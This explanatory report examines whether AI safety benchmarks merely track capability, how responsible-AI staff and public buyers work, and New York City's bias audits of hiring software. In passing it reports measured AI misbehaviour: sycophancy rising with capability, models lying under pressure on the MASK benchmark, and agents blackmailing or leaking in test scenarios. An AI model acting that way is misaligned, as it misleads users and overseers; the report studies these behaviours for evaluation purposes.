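| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy warrants | 20.1% |
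| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The last result is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more in general will usually know more about dangerous biology. It is more surprising that the more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

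A benchmark's subject did not reliably indicate how closely its scores correlated with general ability. Scores on older tests of resistance to trick questions rose with ability, while scores on jailbreak tests did not, although researchers class both as tests of "adversarial robustness". The formula used to measure calibration also affected the correlation. Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with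 20.1% for the calibration error in the table, which does not reward accuracy itself.

The researchers were not neutral about benchmarks, since Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, had helped create ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. But ETHICS did badly in the analysis, which suggests that they weren't simply promoting their own work. As an example of misuse, they cited Google's Gemma team, which had reported a version of the bias test BBQ as a safety result, although the test's makers included that version as a reading-comprehension comparison. Scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

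### Later results

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication. It compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to be more strongly related to ability tests than to other tests with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to ability was negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, so they are not limited to the models Ren's group used.

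Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a bias benchmark. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score. Companies often report it as their only bias result when they release a model.

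Safety benchmarks that do not track capability still measure different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from the 2024 study to compare these benchmarks. Apart from three jailbreak tests, most had little correlation with one another, so a model that resists jailbreaks may still flatter its users.

Some of the 2024 correlations may also have changed. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more popular misconceptions, but even larger ones did better. The 2024 summary predicted that sycophancy would follow the same course. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini models, provides a little evidence for this. In generation 2.5, the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one (1.94 against 1.71 on the study's scale), while in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so (1.46 against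 1.53). Two generations from one company aren't enough to establish a trend.

Correlations from small samples of models can be badly misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −64%, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios also weakened, from −44% to −16%, when the study added newer models and more developers, although this change was within the margin of error. The 26 chat models of 2024 are a better sample than seven, but their correlations could also change with a different set of models.

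### Whether more capable models are safer

Critics of the 2024 paper pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers have usually done more safety work on newer models. Safety scores could therefore rise with capability even if capability didn't cause the increase. The commenter shash42 added that a researcher could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. In reply, adamk accepted that the correlations don't show a causal or intrinsic connection, but called them a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist as models grow.

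There is good evidence that newer and larger models are safer in some respects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found fewer safety violations among newer ones, with a correlation of −61% between release date and violation rate. Larger open models also did better, though Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, larger models scored higher on average in all five series the researchers compared. These gains may come from ability, safety training or both.

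On other benchmarks, more capable models were little or no safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between a widely used rating of general ability and safe behaviour. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which includes much newer models, is about applying human rights to particular lives. In its results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

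A model's safety score can also rise without the model becoming more careful. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined plans that models wrote for robots. It found that the share of safe plans roughly equalled the share a robot could carry out, multiplied by a measure of how well the model took danger into account. Suppose a small model writes workable plans 40% of the time and half of those are safe. Its safety score is 20%. A larger model that writes workable plans 90% of the time, half of them safe, scores 45%. The score has more than doubled, but the larger model is no more careful, and it produces more than twice as many workable plans that are dangerous. In the study, the measure of caution rose much more slowly with model size than planning ability did.

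So a high correlation should make people doubt that a company's safety work caused a gain, but it doesn't show that there was no gain or that the property is unimportant. A chatbot that gives fewer wrong doses because it knows more medicine is safer for patients in that respect. It may also be more useful to a poisoner, which is why the 2024 paper argues that improving some safety properties doesn't necessarily reduce overall risk.

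### The proposed remedy

*Safetywashing* recommends that creators of safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that researchers design benchmarks that don't track capability. It says developers should claim better safety only if they have made "differential progress", meaning that safety has improved relative to other abilities. The paper expresses doubt that asking people to use a benchmark properly, for instance by comparing safety methods on the same model, is enough. It reports that researchers often dropped such rules in later work, and therefore favors measures with a built-in correction for capability.

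*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first gives a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. It then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find the model's usual answer, and counts a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that answer. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. On an ordinary truthfulness test, the larger models would have seemed more honest only because they knew more. MASK does not count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model could improve its score by dodging questions.

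The Center for AI Safety, where many of these researchers work, put MASK and five other tests into a public risk index. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the ability rankings in late 2025 but came ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 was second on ability and had the best risk score. A buyer who took ability as a sign of safety would have chosen a different model from a buyer who used the index.

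A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. A test that gave out random scores would not correlate with anything. A high correlation can even be a sign of success. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that safety methods should work better as developers spend more computing power on them. If all developers adopted such a method, the most capable models would also be the safest, and the relevant benchmarks would track capability closely. The 2024 summary also describes the ideal as training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability. Researchers therefore can't identify safety-washing from the correlation alone. They also need to know what the developer did and how the model compares with others of similar ability.

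### Reading scores as a buyer

Suppose the hospital's procurement questionnaire gives half its marks for ability and half for safety, and lets vendors choose which safety results to submit. Elm's vendor submits its score on the medical myths quiz and wins both halves, largely because the hospital has counted ability twice. If the hospital had asked for jailbreak results, Cedar would have won the safety half. A vendor who expects buyers to reward high quiz scores also has a reason to train for the quiz, as Goodhart's law would predict.

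Safety benchmarks can also favour incompetence. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest on this test, though it was one of the least capable. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, a test in which models read records of what agents did and judge whether the behaviour was unsafe. About 53% of those records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure and outscore five of the 21 models tested.

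Even a sound score may be a poor measure of harm in a hospital. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 68% tested single exchanges rather than conversations. Most of them would not test how a model responds to a patient who mentions chest pain in the fourth message.

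How often people make a risky request also matters. Yu and colleagues noted that Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of harmful requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a large collection of real conversations. On these figures, the model would give a harmful answer about self-harm in roughly 1 of every 100,000 queries and a hateful answer in roughly 7 of every 100,000. The hospital might still worry more about self-harm, because one such answer could lead to a death and its patients may ask about self-harm far more often than the general public. It would learn more by testing each chatbot on questions its patients have asked and having doctors rate how much harm each answer could do.

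## What people who do the work report

A published score doesn't show what a developer did to earn it, but the developer's staff usually know. If the vendor never checked the hospital's patient-sorting software for missed heart attacks, some engineer probably noticed and may have said so in a meeting. Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed such staff and the officials who buy AI systems, usually on condition of anonymity.

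### From ethics owners to responsible-AI teams

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people who dealt with ethics at large technology companies with offices in California. They call these people "ethics owners", because companies call the person responsible for a project its owner. Nearly all the interviewees said their jobs existed because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals over election campaigns, facial recognition and military contracts. They had to turn critics' demands into routines that engineers would accept. One, for example, worked on making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline for rejecting troublesome clients.

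Many ethics owners wanted checklists and software for measuring bias, partly because engineers already knew how to use them. The researchers, Metcalf and colleagues, feared that these tools would offer only "the illusion of completion", so that a company would consider ethics done. One engineer made a similar point, admitting that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

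*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to them, but few of the interviewees had the authority to require anything. They had to win over one team at a time, so the same problem might get fixed in one product and ignored in another. Ali and colleagues call this decoupling. They think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because some of these people did get products changed.

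*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the most recent overview, reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, developers often came across bias by chance or learned of it from a public complaint. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist staff, regular fairness tests, internal audits and compulsory checklists. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

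Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers in the review mention that companies give responsible-AI work less priority than building and releasing AI. Responsible-AI teams are understaffed, and start-ups often have none. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so those five have no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings. The authors warn that the new roles and committees could become "symbolic compliance", as Lauren Edelman found with American employers' anti-discrimination offices.

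### Who can stop a release

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that power lay with product managers, who controlled the schedule and the budget. An ethics worker could recommend a delay but seldom order one. Morgan, a former engineer (all names are pseudonyms), said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

Teams also tended to ask for advice late, when they had trained the model and were about to release it. By then the ethics worker could suggest little except a quick fix or a delay. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, remembered teams that accepted her suggestions in principle but had to "get to launch". Early reviews went better because the team could still change the design. Several interviewees described cases in which the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, which a team can hardly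 accept the week before launch.

Objecting is a personal risk for reviewers who have no formal authority. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to "pull the plug" and would have no protection if he did. Interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds felt this pressure more, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. A formal veto would remove some of the risk. If company rules require every product to pass review before release, a reviewer who says no is doing their job rather than holding up colleagues.

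A veto is of little use if teams never ask for a review. Siva, a director at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was so well managed that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a similar attitude to responsible AI (RAI) at a technology organisation. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on governance and project meetings for several months in 2023, they concluded that the bigger problem was staff who felt no connection to these tools or resisted using them.

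Some companies have set up review boards, but Deng and colleagues describe these as still rare and often lacking clear authority. Outside auditors can't insist on changes either. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. That figure is the share of auditors who had this happen at least once, not the share of recommendations that clients ignored.

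### What deadlines and performance reviews reward

Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners in 2019 talked at nearly every meeting about adding some measure of ethics to annual staff reviews. Those reviews relied on numbers, and one interviewee said the ones that mattered were revenue, launches and user engagement. The complaint had hardly changed by 2023. Dave told Ali and colleagues that if a chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main targets, it "would have just changed everything".

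People who wanted to slow a product down also had to meet a higher standard of proof. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it. This meant predicting the future, which he never saw anyone there manage to do. Meanwhile, the company kept increasing engagement.

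Engineers who received a tool for comparing a model's results across groups often asked which score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. That's a reasonable question for someone with a deadline, who needs to know when to stop. But there was often no legal standard, and the right number depends on how the errors affect people. Some teams decided for themselves when to stop. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. In other studies, practitioners blamed short deadlines for superficial bias checks.

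Companies have since begun to reward some of this work. Several recent studies in the review found that good documentation of model evaluations now counts towards some employees' performance targets, which keeps them doing a laborious task that people used to do unpaid and without being asked. This is an improvement, but a manager can assess a document much more easily than a harm that didn't happen. Suppose one engineer at the hospital's vendor files a complete evaluation for every release, and another delays a release for three weeks because the software seems to miss heart attacks in women. At the annual review, the first engineer has a full record, while the second has a missed deadline and, if the repair works, no incident to show why the delay mattered.

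Forms have one advantage over personal persuasion because they stay in place when managers change. Technology companies reorganise constantly, and James's team had three managers during his three-month internship. Each change can undo months of an ethics worker's efforts to persuade colleagues and can lead a new team to repeat an old project.

### When a checklist helps

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, its intended users, through interviews and repeated rounds of design. Fairness work at the time depended heavily on individuals who cared about it, and pressure to ship products quickly discouraged people from raising concerns. The researchers concluded that a checklist could turn improvised efforts into a regular process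 and give those individuals more influence.

This might help a junior engineer at the hospital's vendor who worries about women with heart attacks. Without a checklist, the engineer is asking the product manager for a favour. If the company's checklist requires separate error rates for women and men, the engineer can point out that the figures are missing, and the manager has to explain why the release should go ahead without them. The checklist helps much less if managers routinely sign off unfinished ones.

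According to this study and later ones, a checklist has to suit the needs of the people who use it, and they need time to do the work it requires. Madaio and colleagues warn that a checklist that doesn't suit its users may be misused. Practitioners in several studies feared that, without enough time and staff, their work would shrink to "check-the-box" exercises. The organisation's culture also affects whether a checklist works, so a good one may fail in a company whose leaders don't care about it.

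A checklist also has to fit the product, because one written for every kind of AI can be too vague to use on any of them. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues examined how practitioners adapted a general fairness checklist to their own work. Data scientists and product managers rewrote items and built them into tools they already used. Deng and colleagues count this as progress, since few practitioners had used fairness checklists in their daily work in 2020. But a team allowed to rewrite the list might also drop the item it would find hardest to satisfy, so someone outside the team should probably approve any deletions.

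The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes in its summary of the 2020 study that no checklist can settle a conflict of values. If the patient-sorting software can catch more heart attacks only by raising more false alarms, someone has to decide how many false alarms the nurses can handle. A checklist can require the team to write down who decided and why. The wording matters, because a team can easily tick "Has the team checked for bias? Yes/No" without discussing it, while "For which patients does the software work worst, and who accepted that?" is difficult to answer without a discussion.

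Most published tools give little help with that conversation. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) read 27 AI ethics toolkits, including software, guides, activities and checklists. Because they studied documents, their findings show what the toolkits' designers expected of users, not what users did. In many toolkits, the designers called for a wide range of people to take part but then set mainly technical tasks for individual engineers. With few exceptions, the toolkits included no advice on how to involve people without technical training or how to deal with power inside a company. An engineer could follow such a toolkit and correctly calculate the error rates for women, but still not know how to persuade a product manager to wait.

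Technical help is still useful. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in most of the studies they reviewed lacked expertise or training. Some thought they had dealt with sex bias once they had deleted the column recording patients' or customers' sex, though a model can often infer sex from other data. The practitioners' evidence can't establish whether a well-designed AI checklist reduces harm, because they were judging what would help them, and nobody counted injuries with and without the list, as researchers have done for surgical checklists.

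### How far to trust these accounts

People who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. The people who declined might have told worse stories, or might have been content and seen no reason to talk. Researchers also often ask interviewees to suggest others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know and agree with each other.

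Nearly every department in a large company thinks it deserves more staff and more say, which weakens complaints from ethics teams as evidence. The same complaints recur across many studies, but this adds only some support when the studies recruit similar people in similar ways. Details that don't flatter the speaker are more persuasive, such as practitioners admitting that their own evaluations were superficial.

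People speak more frankly when they are anonymous, but readers then can't link their accounts to a named product or check what happened to its users. Interviewees also remember disputes from their own side. Researchers can reduce this problem by sitting in on meetings, as they did for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, but few companies allow it, and that study covered only one organisation. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

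Interviews may also miss successes. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so a review that prevented a disaster may remain unknown outside the company. Details can also change when one article cites another. Deng and colleagues write that some organisations explicitly instructed staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". In *Owning Ethics*, this phrase is the researchers' own description of how companies behave, not an instruction that anyone reported receiving.

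Most of the 161 studies concern older systems that make predictions, such as credit scores, rather than generative AI, and only 9 included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose staff may work under different pressures.

### What buyers can check

Buyers see an AI system from outside, and often see very little of it. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves and had to rely on vendors.

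Much of what they acquired never went through a formal purchase. Cities let employees buy cheap items on a government card without inviting bids, on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones. Staff can therefore start using a free chatbot or a transcription service with a small monthly fee without answering any of the questions on the city's procurement form. One employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Three of the seven cities had set up separate AI reviews, which can catch such tools if staff remember to request one.

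When cities did ask questions, they often couldn't judge the answers. Jennifer, who managed a privacy programme, said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy and then wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Officials in another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give false answers. Vendors also refused requests, often by claiming that the information was a trade secret. For example, they withheld accuracy figures for separate demographic groups and would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data.

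When a vendor refused to share information, the outcome depended on who had the authority to say no, as it did inside the technology companies. Rebecca worked in a city where an AI review had to approve each purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary", she rejected the product. Reviewers elsewhere had no such power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Cities also usually had to sign a contract before they could use the system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared.

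The forms that vendors complete can show whether they are as unforthcoming as frustrated buyers say, which interviews can't do. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and read 39 completed AI FactSheets. The FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions, written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. Hundreds of vendors have used it.

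The forms largely support the buyers' accounts. Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark for this. But 21 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a metric without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies had no common basis for comparing products.

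Vendors said so little for several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and some vendors treated them as advertising. Others feared that competitors would read their answers, either on the coalition's website or through a public-records request. Some had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. A blank answer can therefore mean evasion, caution or ignorance, and the buyer can't tell which from the form alone. The coalition mainly checks that vendors have completed the form, and each agency has to decide whether the answers are any good.

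Agencies fill the gap partly by trusting certificates. They often take an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as data security, as a rough sign that the vendor is well run. This is sensible up to a point, but Kuehnert and colleagues note that buyers have no comparable certificate for bias, how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular job. On these questions, the agency relies on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

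Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the coalition while they studied it, still think the form is worth using to start a conversation. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but useful answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trials and exchanges of experience between governments.

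A few cities have measured results themselves. Hana's city had bought a gunshot detection system, and the vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so she and her colleagues devised their own measures. Other employees told Johnson and colleagues that evaluation was the vendor's job, or doubted that they had the time and skill for it. A hospital could measure results from its own patient records if someone on its staff had the time.

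## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain kinds of hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to publish the results. This is a stronger check than the forms vendors fill in when American cities buy AI, which the cities often can't verify. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial AI systems. Researchers, auditors and the state government have since examined the results, so this is probably the best-observed case of a principle (here, fairness) becoming a compulsory procedure.

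### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on all three.

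The notice must tell candidates that they can ask for another form of assessment. But the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Many applicants can therefore opt out only by not applying.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two hospitals buy the same program to score nursing applicants. One interviews whoever gets the highest scores. The other says its recruiters give the score no more weight than references. Only the first hospital needs an audit, though the program may be equally biased at both. Applicants can't see how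 recruiters weigh the score, and the law includes no formal way to challenge the second hospital's account.

The fine for a violation is \$500 to \$1,500 a day. One violation that lasted a full year would cost at most \$547,500, but the law has no rule for whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job advertisement, so the maximum total fine is unclear.

Local Law 144 sets no failing audit result, so an employer whose software selects women at half the rate of men complies as long as it publishes that figure and sends the notices. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists a missing audit, summary or notice as things people can report to the department, but not a biased result. Other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces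 the city's anti-discrimination law.

The council's approach was fairly reasonable. It expected published audits to lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to demand fairer software, and to give the authorities that enforce discrimination law figures they had never had. This works only if employers publish the audits, people can find and understand them, and the figures are reliable.

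### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

That number matters in American employment law because of the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example are exactly at that threshold, and selecting one fewer woman would lower their ratio to 0.78. The rule is only a rough guide, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 requires the ratio but doesn't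 mention the rule.

Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many members of each group scored above the median for the whole sample. But few employers interview as many as half of their applicants. If 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer then interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.14, or 0.43, and the audit isn't required to report that figure.

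Even at the right threshold, equal rates don't prove that a tool judges people well. A program that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), two auditors add that software is one step in a process that also includes interviews and managers' decisions. The audit can show who ranked highly, but not who was hired. Both auditors work for Eticas, which sells fuller audits and software for complying with this law. They gain if buyers find the legal minimum inadequate, but they are right that the ratio leaves out the rest of the hiring process.

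### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023 they trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the searches had missed.

The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The students often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of a report. Some employers put the documents in their website's footer, and others in a list of frequently asked questions. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

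The study doesn't show whether the 95% of employers with no report broke the law. An employer with no report might use no such software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report is evidence of neither compliance nor violation. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 firms that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

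The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began, when the market for these audits was new. Later counts found more reports, but the total was still missing.

### Why an employer might hide an audit

Nearly all the results that Wright and colleagues found were favourable, with only nine of the reports' 386 impact ratios below 0.8. People who audit hiring software doubt that it is this fair. For a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved with the new audits. Auditors told them that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

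Auditors have a reason to describe the market as full of bias, since they sell the remedy. They have much less reason to invent clients who break the law after hiring them, so that claim is more persuasive. Withholding an audit also makes commercial sense. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine, but the department must first learn that the audit exists, so lawyers may well advise clients not to post.

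Suppose 100 employers have their software audited, and half of the audits show a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, but only 10 of the 50 with bad results do, 20% of the published audits will show a low ratio, compared with 50% of all audits. Anyone who relied on the published audits would think the software much fairer than it is. This is similar to what one would expect from Goodhart's law, except that employers can withhold a bad figure instead of having to change it.

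The interviews also showed that auditors often struggled to get the data they needed, and that some feared the law's vagueness would let dishonest firms choose whichever data made them look best. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

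### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. Two of its six authors, including Gerchick, work for the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, but the team published its data and code so others can check the counts. The team spent about 18 months collecting every report it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. It found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors, and covered about 2% of the companies in the Fortune 500.

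In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study found nine low ratios out of 386, but it counted individual ratios, while the 53% counts whole audits. An audit that breaks applicants down by sex, by race and by both together may contain twenty ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. The later study also covered more audits. Its figure shows that employers publish some bad results, so selective publication can't be the full explanation.

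A low ratio isn't always a sign of bias. If ten people from a small group apply and the top group's selection rate is 0.5, selecting four of them gives a ratio of 0.8 and selecting three gives 0.6, so the result depends on one person. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. There was no clear pattern in the rest.

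The city's rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless figures based on small numbers, but many audits therefore include no ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exemption. Auditors would then have to publish some very noisy ratios, so it might be better to require them to combine several years of data for the smallest groups.

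#### Invented applicants

Auditors are supposed to use historical data, meaning records of real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, they may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that isn't historical. About 16% of the reports used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell what kind of data another 9% used.

Some auditors generated the test scores with a random-number function in Python. Such an audit measures the random-number function instead of the hiring software. If the function treats all the invented applicants alike, every group will get about the same average score, however biased the real tool is. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. An employer could post such an audit and truthfully say that an independent auditor had found no disparity. If applicants took this as evidence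 about how the software treats people, posting the audit would meet all three conditions for safety-washing, or at least for its equivalent for fairness.

Other claims went further than the figures supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. The law sets no pass mark, but one auditor used its own to declare whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

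### When the auditor doesn't know who applied

American employers usually ask applicants for their race and sex, but applicants can decline to answer. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some of the people the software had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half. The rules require auditors to report how many people they left out and to calculate the ratios without them.

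Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants whose group is unknown could change the impact ratios. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate could range from *s* / (*n* + *x*), if the software had rejected all of them, to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*), if it had selected all of them. Dividing both rates by the top group's rate gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratios, assuming that the top group's rate doesn't change.

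Suppose the software selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the top group's selection rate was 0.5. The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.90, which is well above the threshold. But there are also 50 applicants whose group is unknown. If all 50 belong to this group, its true selection rate could be as low as 45/150, or 0.30, if none of them were selected, and as high as 95/150, or about 0.63, if all of them were. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere between 0.60 and 1.27, and a ratio above 1 would mean the group was selected at a higher rate than the supposed top group.

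When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70% of the lower bounds fell below 0.8. The share of actual ratios below 0.8 may be smaller, because a group's ratio reaches its lower bound only if every unknown applicant belongs to that group and the software rejected all of them. The unknown applicants can't all belong to every group, so the lower bounds for different groups in the same audit can't all be the actual ratios.

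The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are distributed among the groups in the same way as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it gets 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio can't be lower than (45/110) / 0.5, or 0.82. With far fewer unknown applicants added to each group, fewer ratios can fall below 0.8, and 28% of the lower bounds in the published audits did.

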